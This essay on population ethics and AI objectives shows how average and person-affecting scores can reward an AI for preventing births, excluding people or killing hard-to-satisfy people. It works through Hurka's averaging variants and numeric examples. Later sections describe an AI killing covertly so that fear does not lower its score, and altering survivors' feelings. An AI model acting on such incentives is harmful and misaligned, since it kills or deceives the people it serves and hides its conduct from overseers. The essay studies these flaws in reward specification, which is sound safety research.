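# How average and person-affecting objectives can reward an AI for removing people who are hard to satisfy

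## What is scored, what counts as removal, and how to test for a reward

An AI system that serves many people needs a rule for combining how well it serves each of them. The usual rule is to rate how well it serves each person and average the ratings. The designers then train the system, or choose between versions of it, to maximize that average. Whatever quantity they maximize is the system's objective, or score.

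An average goes up when the numbers in it go up or when low numbers drop out. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), a machine-learning paper, describes a mundane case in which a content recommender is scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. The recommender can improve its score by making better predictions, as its designers wanted, or by changing the distribution of its users until their clicks are easier to predict.

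People who are hard to satisfy need far more resources than others to reach the same satisfaction. If an AI is scored on how satisfied people are and can influence who is born, who counts as a user or who stays alive, it might raise the average by serving these people better. It might also raise the average with fewer resources by ensuring that fewer of them are counted. Whether an objective rewards this depends on how it combines different people's satisfaction. Philosophers have debated how to do this for more than a century, mostly without considering AI.

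Here, an objective "rewards" a behavior if it gives the learner an incentive for it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* says a learner has an incentive to behave in some way when doing so can increase its performance. Whether an incentive exists therefore depends on the score and the available actions. The paper calls an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if the incentive were not there. It tests learners in small environments, each with an intended and an unintended route to a better score, to see which learners take the unintended one. An objective can therefore reward removing people even if a particular system trained on it never removes anyone, perhaps because it lacks the means or has never come across the option.

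### Totals, averages and the ranking of populations

Satisfaction is the extent to which a person gets what they prefer. In the worked examples, it is a number from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Philosophers more often write about well-being, which can also be negative because a life can be worse than no life, but the arithmetic is the same.

The two obvious scores are total and average well-being. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, compares a world of 100 people at well-being level 10 with a world of 200 people at level 5. Both worlds contain 1,000 units of well-being, so they score the same on the total, but the smaller world scores twice as high on the average.

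A population axiology is a rule that ranks outcomes like these, in which different numbers of people or different people exist. Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, surveys the main ones and finds serious objections to all of them, including ranking by the total, which she calls "totalism", and ranking by the average, which she calls "averagism". A momentary average takes the people alive at each moment, while a whole-life average takes everyone who ever lives and scores each life as a whole. Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, showed that these two versions of the average have different consequences.

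On person-affecting views, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Since it is hard to see how coming into existence could be better for the person concerned, many who hold such views are, in the philosopher Jan Narveson's phrase, "neutral about making happy people". An AI objective based on this idea might count only the people already alive. It would leave out a new person's satisfaction but still include any satisfaction that existing people lose because of that person's arrival.

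### While nobody comes or goes

For a fixed group of people, total and average scores rank the AI's options the same way, because the average is the total divided by the number of people, and that number is the same whatever the AI does. For ten people, an option with a total of 9.25 beats one with a total of 9, and its average of 0.925 beats 0.9. *The Sum of Averages* (Grill, 2023) traces the point to Henry Sidgwick, who complained that his fellow utilitarians had overlooked how present actions affect the number of future people. When the number of people can change, the two scores often rank options differently, and Sidgwick chose the total.

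Most of machine learning averages over a fixed set. Training a model usually means finding the settings with the lowest average error, or loss, over a given set of examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation. Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, observes that researchers also rate search engines and recommenders by averaging a measure of usefulness over users or queries. He calls average utilitarianism an implicit value in almost every experiment in that field. He adds that because researchers compare systems on the same users, they can skip dividing by the number of users and use the ordinary utilitarian sum.

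Work on aligning language models with many people's preferences also treats the population as fixed. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether current training methods satisfy users on average, which they regard as a minimal requirement. They describe the users by a probability distribution over utilities between 0 and 1, and rate a training method by comparing the best achievable average utility with the average it reaches. Nothing the model does can change the distribution. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, maximise a weighted sum of the welfare of a fixed number of people, with weights that add up to one.

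This formula works for the questions those papers ask, but it doesn't specify how to score the outcome if one of the N people drops out. The score is an average if the designers rescale the remaining weights to add up to one, and a total if they leave the weights alone. The formula fits both readings because N never changes in it. Greaves makes the general point that settling how to rank outcomes for a fixed population does not settle how to rank them when the population varies, because a whole family of rules agrees on all the fixed cases. No amount of testing on a fixed set of users can therefore tell an average objective from a total one. The difference shows only when the system has some influence over who is in the set.

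Hard-to-satisfy people can do badly even when the set of people is fixed. Diaz gives the case of three users, whom one system serves at levels 1, 0 and 0 and another at 0.3 each. The average favours the first system, which fails two of the three. Totals and averages equally permit this neglect, which stops short of removing anyone from the set.

### Preventing, excluding, killing

Removal is any act that keeps or takes a person out of the counted population, the people whose satisfaction enters the score. An AI could prevent a person's birth, exclude someone who goes on living, or kill them. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which studies existential risk and economic growth under transformative AI, an AI that maximises average utility would prefer a small population, achieved by anything from birth control policies to outright killing, whereas one that maximises total utility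 would favour an enormous population of lives barely worth living.

Exclusion is less dramatic and much easier to do by accident. Diaz mentions a designer who wants high expected utility for users but averages only over subscribers. Users the system serves badly can drop out of that average while their searches keep failing.

Preventing a birth, excluding a person from the count, and killing someone each leave one fewer person to count, but they differ in ways that affect which objectives reward them. A person whose birth the AI prevents never exists to be worse off, which matters a great deal on person-affecting views. An excluded person still exists and may be just as dissatisfied, so only the record has improved. He may also keep using resources that the AI does not control, in which case excluding him frees none of them. A person whom the AI kills loses the rest of his life, and whether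 his life stays in the score depends on whether the average is momentary or whole-life.

Grill objects to philosophers phrasing the problem in terms of killing, because killing usually has large bad side effects. He prefers to ask whether an early death would in itself make things better. But the side effects do matter for an AI's score, since other people's grief and fear lower their satisfaction. The calculation should weigh that loss against whatever the removal frees up.

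### The removal test

An objective rewards a removal if the score is higher with the person gone than with the person present. For totals and averages, this test reduces to two short inequalities.

Let there be n people, at least two, with average satisfaction m. Their total is n × m. One of them has satisfaction u. Removing that person takes u out of the total. It may also release resources that make the others more satisfied; call the sum of their gains the freed gain, G. If the removal hurts the others in some way, subtract the harm from G, which can then be negative. After the removal:

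- the total is nm − u + G;
- the number of people is n − 1;
- the average is (nm − u + G) / (n − 1).

Removal changes the total by G − u, so it raises the total exactly when the others gain more (G) than the removed person had (u).

Removal raises the average exactly when (nm − u + G) / (n − 1) > m. Multiplying both sides by n − 1 gives nm − u + G > nm − m, which simplifies to **u < m + G**. When this holds, the average rises by (m + G − u) / (n − 1).

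When G is zero, the condition for the average is the familiar fact that removing a below-average member raises the average, which Grill states for any set of numbers. When G is positive, even a person well above the average can satisfy the condition if he uses enough of what others could use. If scores run from 0 to 1 and m + G is more than 1, everyone satisfies it, including someone whose every preference the AI has met.

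The two thresholds differ by m, the average satisfaction. When m is positive, any removal that raises the total also raises the average. Most of the trouble with averages comes from people with u at or above G but below m + G, whose removal raises the average without raising the total.

The inequalities also refine the claim in *The Economics of p(doom)* that an averaging AI would want low numbers. Such an AI gains from a smaller population as such when people compete for something, and otherwise only from the absence of particular people. If ten people are equally satisfied and removing one releases nothing, then u equals m and G is zero, so the average doesn't change. But suppose ten identical people each need 1 unit of some resource for full satisfaction and share 5 units, so each is at 0.5. If one is removed, the other nine share the 5 units and rise to about 0.56, although nobody was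 below average to begin with. Total satisfaction stays at 5.

Unlike averages, totals need a zero point, as Greaves notes. Adding or subtracting the same amount from everyone's number moves u and m together, so the condition for the average stays the same. The condition for the total compares u with a gain, which does not move, so the shift can change whether the total rewards a removal. A machine-learning loss, for example, puts zero at perfect performance and counts everything else as a shortfall. On such a scale every imperfectly satisfied person contributes a negative amount, and removing any of them improves the total unless the removal hurts others enough to cancel the gain. The welfare measure of Wojtowicz and colleagues puts zero at what a person would get by choosing at random between two options, so anyone whom the model serves worse than a coin toss is below zero. That is harmless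 in their setting, but if an AI could change the population, a sum on this scale would reward it for removing such people even if their removal released nothing for others.

### Ten people and ten units

A small example illustrates the conditions. Ten people share 10 units of a resource. Nine of them need 1 unit each to be fully satisfied, and the tenth needs 4. Each person's satisfaction equals the fraction of their need that is met, so 1 unit brings the tenth person to 0.25.

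The AI gives everyone 1 unit. This is also the best it can do by either score, because a unit gives each of the nine 1.0 of satisfaction and the tenth only 0.25. The total is 9.25 and the average is 0.925.

Removing the tenth person leaves nine who are already fully satisfied. They have no use for the spare unit, so G is zero. The total falls to 9 and the average rises to 1.0. This matches the conditions, since 0.25 is not less than 0 but is less than 0.925 + 0.

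In a variant of the example, the tenth person uses 2 units that the AI cannot withhold, perhaps because the law guarantees them, and reaches a satisfaction of 0.5. The other nine share the remaining 8 units and have a combined satisfaction of 8, so the total is 8.5 and the average is 0.85. Removing the tenth person frees the 2 units. The nine need only one of them to be fully satisfied, so G is 1, the total rises to 9 and the average to 1.0. This time both scores reward the removal, because the tenth person's 0.5 is less than G and also less than the original average plus G, which is 1.85.

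| | Tenth person's satisfaction (u) | Freed gain (G) | Total before → after | Average before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides all shares | 0.25 | 0 | 9.25 → 9 | 0.925 → 1.0 |
| Tenth person keeps 2 units | 0.5 | 1 | 8.5 → 9 | 0.85 → 1.0 |

The tenth person is better served in the variant, at 0.5 instead of 0.25, but removing them raises the average by 0.15 instead of 0.075. A guarantee protects the person from neglect but also makes their absence worth more to everyone else.

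The total behaves differently in the two rows because an AI that decides all the shares can give a costly person nothing. It can then serve the others exactly as it would if that person were gone, so removal adds nothing to the total. If it has only 9 units for ten people, the tenth person gets none and is at 0, and the total is 9 whether or not that person exists. The average is 0.9 with the tenth person and 1.0 without, because a person at zero still counts in the division. An AI maximising the average can therefore still gain by removing someone it already gives nothing.

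### Hard to satisfy is not the same as badly off

The tenth person may be the poorest or unhappiest of the ten, but there are other possibilities. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished them in *Equality of What?*, a 1979 lecture on what egalitarians should equalise. He first observes that John may be easy to please and Jeremy not. He then imagines a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. Maximising the sum of utility gives the wizard more money, so the disabled person has less income and also gets less satisfaction from each unit of it. Sen adds that a person with low utility can still gain a great deal from the next unit of income, in which case maximising the sum favours that person. The problem arises for people who have low utility and would also gain little from more income.

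The same qualification applies to removal. Suppose the tenth person needs only 1 unit, like everyone else, but is getting 0.25 units because of some failure of service. Their satisfaction is 0.25, as in the original example, so the removal condition taken by itself gives the same answer. But the AI has 0.75 units to spare, and giving them to this person brings all ten people's satisfaction to 1.0. The average is then the same as it would be after removal, and the total is 10 instead of 9. This person is badly off but not hard to satisfy, so an AI maximising the average gains nothing by removing them rather than helping them. A fair test therefore compares removal with the best the AI could do with the person still there.

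The opposite case is a person who is hard to satisfy and doing very well. Sen mentions people who need to be "deluged in champagne and buried in caviar" to reach the level that others get from a sandwich and beer. Suppose the tenth person has a secure claim to the 4 units they need and is fully satisfied, while the other nine share 6 units. The total is 7 and the average is 0.7. Removing the tenth person, who is the best-off in the group, would raise the total to 9 and the average to 1.0. G is 3, far more than the tenth person's own satisfaction of 1.

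Sen's third example is a disabled person who is no worse off than others in utility because he has a jolly disposition or low aspirations. Suppose that in the ten-person setting he needs half a unit and is at 1.0. Neither score rewards removing him when the others already have all they need. Sen objects that the man's contentment also leaves him with no claim to help under any measure based only on utility, whatever disadvantages his disability brings.

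The number also doesn't reflect why someone needs more to be satisfied. In *What is Equality?*, Dworkin (1981) imagines a parent drawing up a will for several children, including one who is blind, a playboy with expensive tastes, a sculptor who works in expensive material and a poet with humble needs. A parent who aims at equal welfare has to decide whether expensive tastes should count in the same way as handicaps. An AI whose objective contains only satisfaction treats them the same by default. If the blind child and the playboy both need 4 units, the objective treats each of them as it treats the tenth person.

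### The scale decides who looks hard to satisfy

All of this assumes that 0.25 for one person means the same as 0.25 for another, which preferences alone do not establish. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* explains that if a person's preferences are consistent enough, numbers can represent how strong they are relative to each other. But the unit is arbitrary for each person, so the numbers give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka. Someone has to choose a common scale. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which proposes an AI objective that averages over people, concedes that there is no rigorous basis for adding different people's utilities.

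The best-known fix is the zero-one rule, which sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1. A satisfaction scale from "not at all" to "fully" does roughly the same thing. The rule leaves open which options to include, so it is less neutral than it sounds. Suppose two tenants, Ada and Ben, have four possible places to live: a shack, a flat, a house and a palace. In arbitrary units, Ada values them at 0, 8, 9 and 10. Ben, who strongly prefers the palace, values them at 0, 2, 3 and 10.

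| Way of fixing the scale | Both in a house | Both in a palace |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one over all four options | Ada 0.90, Ben 0.30 | Ada 1.00, Ben 1.00 |
| Zero-one over the options on offer (no palace) | Ada 1.00, Ben 1.00 | not available |
| Worst option 0, all four options add up to 1 | Ada 0.33, Ben 0.20 | Ada 0.37, Ben 0.67 |

If the AI can offer nothing better than a house, Ben counts as hard to satisfy on the top line and perfectly content on the middle one, though his preferences are the same in both. The bottom line uses an alternative that Sen proposed to show that the zero-one rule has no special claim to fairness. On that line, Ben is less satisfied than Ada in a house, but in a palace Ada lowers the average, even though she has what she most wants.

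*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues against setting a new scale for each set of available options, because this leads to circular recommendations, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. The paper is mainly about weighing moral theories against each other, but the argument seems to work just as well for comparing people. If so, it counts against the middle line and in favour of scales on which unattainable wishes lower a person's score, as they would Ben's.

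The paper itself tentatively favours rescaling everyone's numbers so that they have the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* applies this to an AI that maximises the sum over billions of people, and considers a man who assigns the maximum to exactly one outcome and the minimum to all others. His numbers hardly vary, so equalising the variance stretches the gap between his favourite and the rest. With a million equally weighted outcomes, that gap is about 1,000 units, while the whole range is about 3.5 for someone whose satisfaction is spread evenly from worst to best. He outweighs nearly 300 such people, and with enough possible outcomes he outweighs everybody. Under the zero-one rule, the same man is at 0 in every outcome but one, which makes him about as clear a candidate for removal as an average objective could have.

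Some frameworks leave the choice open. Gölz and colleagues require only that utilities lie between 0 and 1, which they note is a weaker assumption than the usual normalisations. That allows a user whose utilities all fall between 0 and 0.1. No response could bring that user above 0.1, so if the population could change, the user would always be below any ordinary average.

A designer could instead choose the scale to get a particular outcome, giving extra weight to a disabled person's satisfaction so that the sum directs resources towards him. Sen discusses this approach and sees little merit in it. One can always scale utilities to reflect what matters morally, but the numbers then no longer describe how much anyone gains, and the moral judgements are all made in choosing the scale.

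## Averages over the people alive, which reward killing

The examples so far gave each person a single number, but satisfaction rises and falls over a life, so an average over people also needs a rule for combining different times. In 1982, when philosophers were discussing "average utilitarianism" as a single theory, Hurka pointed out that its recommendations depend on this rule and on whether people or times are combined first. He counted six versions just among those that cover every person and every time in human history.

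A designer can average happiness across people and add it up across times in either order. Hurka's A1 adds up each person's happiness over their whole life and then averages the lives. His A2 averages the happiness of the people alive at each moment and then adds up the moments. On A1, killing a happy person lowers the score because their shortened life contains less happiness and still counts in the average. On A2, a dead person is left out of every later average.

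Hurka imagines a world in which everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year except one man, who gets 900. The happiest person today gets 10. A2 still requires killing him, because his presence would lower the average at every future moment. If the world has 1,000 people, the average is 999.9 with him and 1,000 without him, so each year of his absence adds 0.1 to the score, while taking 900 units off total happiness.

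A2 averages happiness across people but adds it up across times, and Hurka doubts that anything could justify treating the two differently. Two of his other versions average over both. A4 averages the happiness of the people alive at each moment and then averages the moments. A3 averages the happiness within each life and then averages the lives.

A4 rewards killing the man at 900, just as A2 does. It can also reward ending humanity. Suppose everyone in history has had at least 1,000 units a year, but a change in the climate will leave everyone with 900 from now on. Any further moment with people in it would lower the average over moments, so ending humanity would be better on A4. A2 does not reward this, because a moment at 900 adds 900 to the sum and an empty moment adds nothing.

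For A3, Hurka describes a person who has enjoyed 1,000 units in every year so far and will enjoy 900 in every year to come. If he is 40 and would otherwise live to 80, his lifetime average will fall to 950 if he lives on and stay at 1,000 if he dies now. A3 therefore requires killing him, however happy other people are. He may be the happiest person alive and likely to remain so, in which case A4 favours keeping him alive. A2 and A4, but not A3, favour killing someone who has had 100 units a year and can expect 200 in a world where the average is 1,000.

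A scale from 0 to 1 leads naturally to A3, even though A3 sounds contrived. A designer who measures satisfaction as the fraction of a person's preferences that are met, and wants one figure for a whole life, will probably take the mean over the years. A person then lowers the score by living on if their remaining years would be less satisfied than their average so far.

| | How to calculate it | Whose death raises the score, if it affects nobody else | When ending humanity raises the score |
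|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | Average the people alive at each moment, then add up the moments | People who would be below the average of those alive | Never, while future averages are positive |
| A4 | Average the people alive at each moment, then average the moments | People who would be below the average of those alive | When future moments would be worse than the past average |
| A3 | Average the years within each life, then average the lives | People whose remaining years would be below their own past average | When future lives would be worse than the past average |

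The last two of Hurka's six versions add up across people and average across times. He thinks they are probably the least attractive and leaves their consequences to the reader. The version that averages within each life and then adds up the lives gives the same reward as A3 for killing people who are past their best.

### Which average the critics had in mind

The claim that average utilitarianism requires killing below-average people was already familiar in 1982. Hurka attributes it to James Meade, Robert Nozick, Peter Singer, Richard Henson, Philip Devine, Robert Scott and Wayne Sumner. He doubts that they all had A2 in mind, since other averages have the same consequence.

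Nozick (1974) raises the matter briefly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, while discussing how people may treat animals. He writes that a rule of maximising the average would let someone kill everyone else if doing so left the killer "ecstatic". In brackets, he dismisses the objection that the average would drop after the killer's own death.

Whether that objection works depends on the version of the average. Suppose people would otherwise continue for 1,000 years at an average of 0.8, and the killer would live alone for 50 years at 1.0. The massacre scores higher on A4, by 1.0 to 0.8, but lower on A2, by 50 to 800, because years with nobody alive add nothing. So the reply that Nozick rules out is a good one for a defender of A2, though it doesn't help with Hurka's man at 900, whose death leaves everyone else alive.

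Greaves (2017) gives the most careful recent statement of the objection in *Climate change and optimum population*, where she calls A2 "instantaneous averagism". She imagines a world that always has people at each whole-number level from 100 to 110, where each person stays at the same level for life and even 100 is an extremely good life. On A2, it would be better if everyone below 110 died as soon as possible. Letting them live would be much better for them and worse for nobody, so A2 violates the Pareto principle, which holds that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Greaves considers such principles among the least controversial in moral philosophy, and argues that even someone willing to accept the drawbacks of a whole-life average should reject A2.

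She adds that writers on the optimum size of the human population fairly often rely on something like A2 without saying so. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, similarly observe that macroeconomists and climate economists often score policies by adding up an average for each period, partly because it is easy to compute and partly out of tradition. These economists don't always specify whether the average describes how well people are doing during the period or how well the whole lives of people born in it go. If it describes how people are doing during the period, the score has A2's problem with early deaths.

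### Averages that start from now

In a footnote, Hurka mentions that some averages covering only future people and future times also require killing below-average people, though they differ slightly on who is below average. That difference can matter a good deal. Suppose ten people each have 1,000 units of happiness a year, and nine of them have 50 years left to live while the tenth has 5. On A2, nobody is below average. But if the score adds up each person's remaining happiness and then averages over the people, nine are at 50,000 and the tenth is at 5,000, for an average of 45,500. If the tenth person dies before the count begins, the average is 50,000. This score therefore rewards killing the old and the terminally ill, however happy they are.

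A1 makes the same calculation over whole lives and gives no reward for killing the tenth person, because his life stays in the average whenever he dies. An AI that is planning ahead can't safely leave the past out of A1, even though it can't change the past, because anyone who dies before the count begins disappears from the number of people it divides by. It can safely leave the past out of the total and A2, because both are sums, and past moments contribute the same amount to them whatever the AI chooses.

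A designer who used standard methods and asked for average satisfaction would also get A2, even without having heard of it. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns to choose the actions that bring the largest sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. If the reward at each step is the average satisfaction of the people then alive, that sum is A2 from the present onwards. Some systems maximise the average reward per step instead, which gives A4 if steps with nobody alive don't count.

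In the notation of the removal test, a removal adds (m + G − u) / (n − 1) to the reward at each step for as long as the person would otherwise have lived. These values can change from step to step, so the total gain or loss depends on how far ahead the AI looks. For example, nine people are at 0.9, and a tenth will be at 0.5 for two years while recovering from an illness, then at 1.0 for twenty years. Killing the tenth person raises the average by 0.04 in each of the two bad years and lowers it by 0.01 in each of the twenty good ones. An AI that looks two years ahead gains 0.08 in total from killing this person, while one that looks ahead all 22 years loses 0.12. Planning further ahead protects people who are only temporarily below average, but not someone who always will be.

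### Assigning whole lives to years

Grill tries to keep the sum over times without rewarding killing. He proposes averaging lifetime well-being, so that an early death counts against the score, but taking a separate average for each year and adding up the years. He must then decide which year or years a life belongs to.

Counting each life in every year the person is alive brings back the reward for killing. In Grill's example, one person lives to 80 with a lifetime well-being of 90. A second person can live to 80 with a lifetime well-being of 50, or die at 70 with 48. If both live to 80, the average is 70 in each year, and the yearly averages sum to 5,600. If the second person dies at 70, the average is 69 for 70 years and then 90 for the last ten, and the sum is 5,730. The sum is higher because the early death removes a below-average life from ten of the yearly averages, even though it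 lowers the victim's lifetime well-being by 2 points.

Spreading a life's well-being evenly over its years fails in a similar way. Someone who has had 2 units a year, like everyone else, could gain ten more years at 1.8 from a medical treatment, but the score is higher if they go untreated. Assigning each life to the year of death fails too. In another of Grill's examples, a person loses 10 units of well-being by dying a year early, but the sum rises from 100 to 135 because the death falls in a year with a low average.

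Grill settles on grouping people by year of birth. Killing someone can't change that year, so an early death can affect the score only by making the life worse. This removes the reward for killing, but Tarsney and colleagues show that the score can still go up when everyone is worse off. For example, if two people born in one period have lifetime welfare of 21 and 31, and one person born in the next has 11, the averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If the person at 21 is instead born in the second period and everyone loses 1 unit, the averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45. The score rises because moving someone from a group where they are below average to one where they are above average raises both averages.

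### The next-lowest person

Removing the person with the lowest score raises the average, which can leave people who were above the old average below the new one. Suppose an AI serves four people who score 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. It has already done what it can for each of them, and removing one would not free up anything for the others.

| Satisfaction of the people left | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|
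| 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.85 | 3.4 |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.90 | 2.7 |
| 1.0, 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The person at 0.9 starts above the average. After one removal they are exactly at the average, and after two they are below it and would be removed next.

As long as people are unequally satisfied, the least satisfied person is below the average, so removing that person raises the score. The removals stop when everyone left is equally satisfied, as with the people at 110 in the example from Greaves. If people compete for something, the removals continue past that point. With the ten identical people who share 5 units, each removal raises the average until five people are left, all fully satisfied.

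Even then the AI may have reason to kill more people. People fall ill, grow old and come to want things they can't have, and anyone whose satisfaction drops for good becomes the new least satisfied person.

In a large population, removing one person hardly changes the average. With a million people whose satisfaction is measured from 0 to 1, one removal adds at most about a millionth if it frees no resources for others, and an AI could easily find better uses for its time. But an AI that maximizes the average has much more to gain from a policy of killing. If satisfaction is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, and removing the lower half of the population raises it to 0.75.

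### Grief, fear and the wish to live

An average utilitarian can answer that nobody would be better off in such a world. Relatives would grieve, everyone else would fear being next, and the victims want to live. This reply holds in many cases, and the removal test gives a way to check it, because G is what the others gain minus what they lose.

If removing someone frees no resources, the average rises only as long as the survivors' combined loss is smaller than m − u, the gap between the average and the victim's satisfaction. For the person at 0.7 in the example above, the gap is 0.15, so the killing lowers the score if each of the three survivors loses more than 0.05 for as long as the victim would have lived. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap can never be more than 1, however many people there are. In a city of a million, a killing would lower the score if every survivor became slightly over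 a millionth less satisfied. An AI that kills openly in a large population that can only worry about it would therefore lose far more than it gains from each death.

The reply is weaker when the harm doesn't last. Suppose the three survivors each lose 0.3 for one year and then recover completely. Instead of staying at 0.85, the average is 0.6 in that year and 0.9 in every later year. The AI makes up the loss by the end of the sixth year. If the victim would have lived another forty years, the yearly averages over that period add up to 1.7 more than they would have without the killing.

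Fear also depends on people knowing about the killings. Nozick asks whether utilitarians would allow killing people painlessly "in the night, provided one didn't first announce it". If the deaths look natural, people still grieve, but they don't fear the AI. Some of that grief would have come anyway when the victim died later, and a victim without friends or family may leave nobody to grieve. If the score falls when people are afraid, the AI has an incentive to hide the killings.

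Keeping a killing secret does less to protect the average if satisfaction means that people's preferences are met, whether or not they know it. If an AI kills a woman's son and she believes he has moved abroad, her wish that he be alive is still unmet. But an AI's designers would probably measure satisfaction by what people report or how they behave, and neither would reveal a loss she doesn't know about.

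A person's wish to live may be their strongest preference, but it gives them little protection. Once they are dead, their satisfaction no longer counts in an average over the people alive, unless the designers keep the dead in the score, for example at zero. Fear of being killed would lower the person's satisfaction while they are still alive, which gives the AI a reason to kill without warning.

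Grief can even make the bereaved into targets. Suppose the person at 0.7 is a close friend of the person at 0.8, who would fall to 0.5 if the friend died. Killing only the person at 0.7 leaves 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, an average of 0.8, which is worse than the original 0.85. Killing both friends also removes the only person who would grieve, leaving 1.0 and 0.9, an average of 0.95.

If an AI removes everyone, nobody is left to grieve or be afraid. Under A2, this never raises the score if people's future satisfaction would be positive, since an empty world adds nothing. Under A4, it raises the score whenever the future would be worse than the past average, as in Hurka's case of the changed climate, and no grief or fear offsets the gain.

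An AI might also be able to change how the survivors feel, with drugs or by persuading them that the deaths were for the best. But if it can easily make a grieving person content, it can perhaps do the same for the dissatisfied person it would otherwise kill, and then it gains nothing by killing them. Altering the survivors therefore defeats the reply only if they are easier to change than the victim. They may well be easier to change when the victim is in chronic pain or wants something the AI can't provide, since the survivors only need to stop minding the deaths.

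Nozick objects that the reply gives the wrong reason for forbidding murder. He doubts that we forbid it only to spare potential victims from worrying, and he asks what they would be worried about if that were the reason. He concludes that a utilitarian has to supplement the theory, and that the supplement may become the main theory.

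## Averages over whole lives, which reward preventing births

Nozick's objection is aimed at averages over the people alive. A defender of averages can instead adopt Hurka's A1, which adds up the satisfaction in each life and averages these totals across everyone who ever lives. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call A1 the most plausible of the many versions of the average.

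Few philosophers accept any of these versions. Grill names Pressman, who wrote *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* (2015), as a notable exception. Grill himself sees some value in averages. A very large total could mean that everyone is doing well, or only that a great many people have lives barely worth living, whereas a very high average means that many people must have great lives. He also thinks most of us hope that the people born in 2100 will have good lives, without hoping that there will be a lot of them.

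The best argument for A1 in particular is that it doesn't reward killing as such, because the victim's shortened life stays in the average. Chappell (2010) defends whole-life averages on this ground in the blog post *Killing and Average Utility*. If a death was bad for the person who died, it lowers the average, all else equal.

Chappell adds that counting whole lives helps with a related worry, that killing someone and replacing them with someone slightly happier might be an improvement. A1 penalizes such replacement especially heavily. Suppose a person would have 80 units of satisfaction over a whole life, but an AI kills them halfway, at 40 units, and creates a successor who gets 44. The total rises from 80 to 84, but the average falls from 80 to 42 because there are now two lives instead of one.

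### When killing still pays

Let n be the number of people who ever live. If an AI kills one of them, the victim loses d, the satisfaction they would have had in their remaining years, and the others together gain G. As long as the death doesn't affect who is born later, n stays the same and the average changes by (G − d) / n. So A1 rewards a killing exactly when the total does.

Preventing a birth does change n, and the condition from the removal test applies with lifetime levels in place of momentary ones. If m is the average lifetime level and u is the lifetime level the person would have had, preventing the birth raises the average whenever u < m + G.

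The ten people from the earlier example show how much these conditions differ. Assume that they are the only people who ever live, that they all live through the same 80 years, and that a fully satisfied year counts as 1 unit. The table gives the average life under A1.

| | Tenth person lives to 80 | AI kills the tenth person at 40 | AI prevents the tenth person's birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides all shares | 74 | 73 | 80 |
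| Tenth person keeps 2 units | 68 | 70 | 80 |

When the AI decides all the shares, the tenth person loses 10 units of satisfaction by dying at 40 and nobody else gains, so the average falls. When the tenth person has a claim to 2 units of the resource every year, they lose 20 units of satisfaction by dying at 40, but the other nine gain 40 in total, so the average rises. Chappell's argument doesn't cover this second case, because it compares outcomes in which everything else is equal. Whole-life averaging therefore fails to protect people who are already born, are hard to satisfy and use resources that the AI can't withhold.

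Killing a person can also raise the average by preventing her descendants from being born. Suppose the average life contains 80 units, and killing a 30-year-old woman would take 45 units from hers. Each descendant she would otherwise have would get 70, which is 10 below the average. Preventing five such lives removes a total shortfall of 50, more than the 45 she loses, so the average rises. An AI that could prevent the births without killing her would do better still, because it would avoid the loss of 45. Killing her is the best option only if the AI has no gentler way to prevent the births, or if the gentler ways would lower the score by more than the loss of her remaining years would.

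Grill mentions one more exception, for people whose remaining time would be bad for them. Dying earlier would make their lives better as a whole, and he finds it intuitive that this improves the outcome, though he doesn't conclude that anyone should cause the death. On a scale whose lowest value is 0, no remaining year can count as worse than nothing, so this exception never arises.

### Good lives that lower the average

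In the first row of the table, the AI loses 1 point by killing the tenth person and gains 6 by preventing their birth. A1 rewards preventing the birth of anyone whose life would fall below the average, however good that life would be and even if preventing it frees nothing for others.

Hurka imagines a history in which lives have contained 100,000 units of happiness on average, on a scale where the best lives today contain 1,000. Then the climate changes and winter disappears. Without ice and snow, lives from now on will contain only 90,000 units. A1 requires everyone to stop having children and let humanity die out. If 100 billion people have lived so far, another 10 billion at 90,000 would bring the average down to about 99,091.

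Grief and fear could reduce what an AI gains by killing people, but they offer less protection against preventing births, because nobody has to die early and nobody mourns a person who never existed. People who want children would still be less satisfied, and the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to look after them. In Hurka's case, preventing a birth raises the average as long as the people who do exist lose less than 10,000 units between them, a ninth of what one of them gets in a lifetime. An AI that could provide good care and company might keep the loss well below that.

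The large number of past lives doesn't remove the incentive to prevent births. Each birth changes an average over 100 billion lives very little, but so does anything else the AI might do. If the average is 100,000, preventing one life at 90,000 raises the score about as much as giving an existing person 10,000 more units, because the AI divides both by roughly the same number.

Since A1 adds up the satisfaction in a life, it also discourages the birth of people who would die young, even if they are easy to satisfy. A child with an inherited illness who is fully satisfied every year but dies at 40 gets 40 units. If the average life contains 70, the score is higher without that child. Someone who is satisfied at only 0.8 but lives to 100 gets 80 units and raises the average. Hurka gives the extreme case, in which A1 prefers a vastly longer life where no moment is more than barely worth having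 to a shorter life, however good the shorter one is.

In the comments on Chappell's post, a reader named Nick describes a case in which everyone involved wants the births to go ahead. People discover that they can make their own lives much better by creating simulated people, who can live only about 20 years. Humanity agrees that these lives would be worth living, and the first few simulated people are very happy to exist. An average utilitarian then objects that they are making the world worse.

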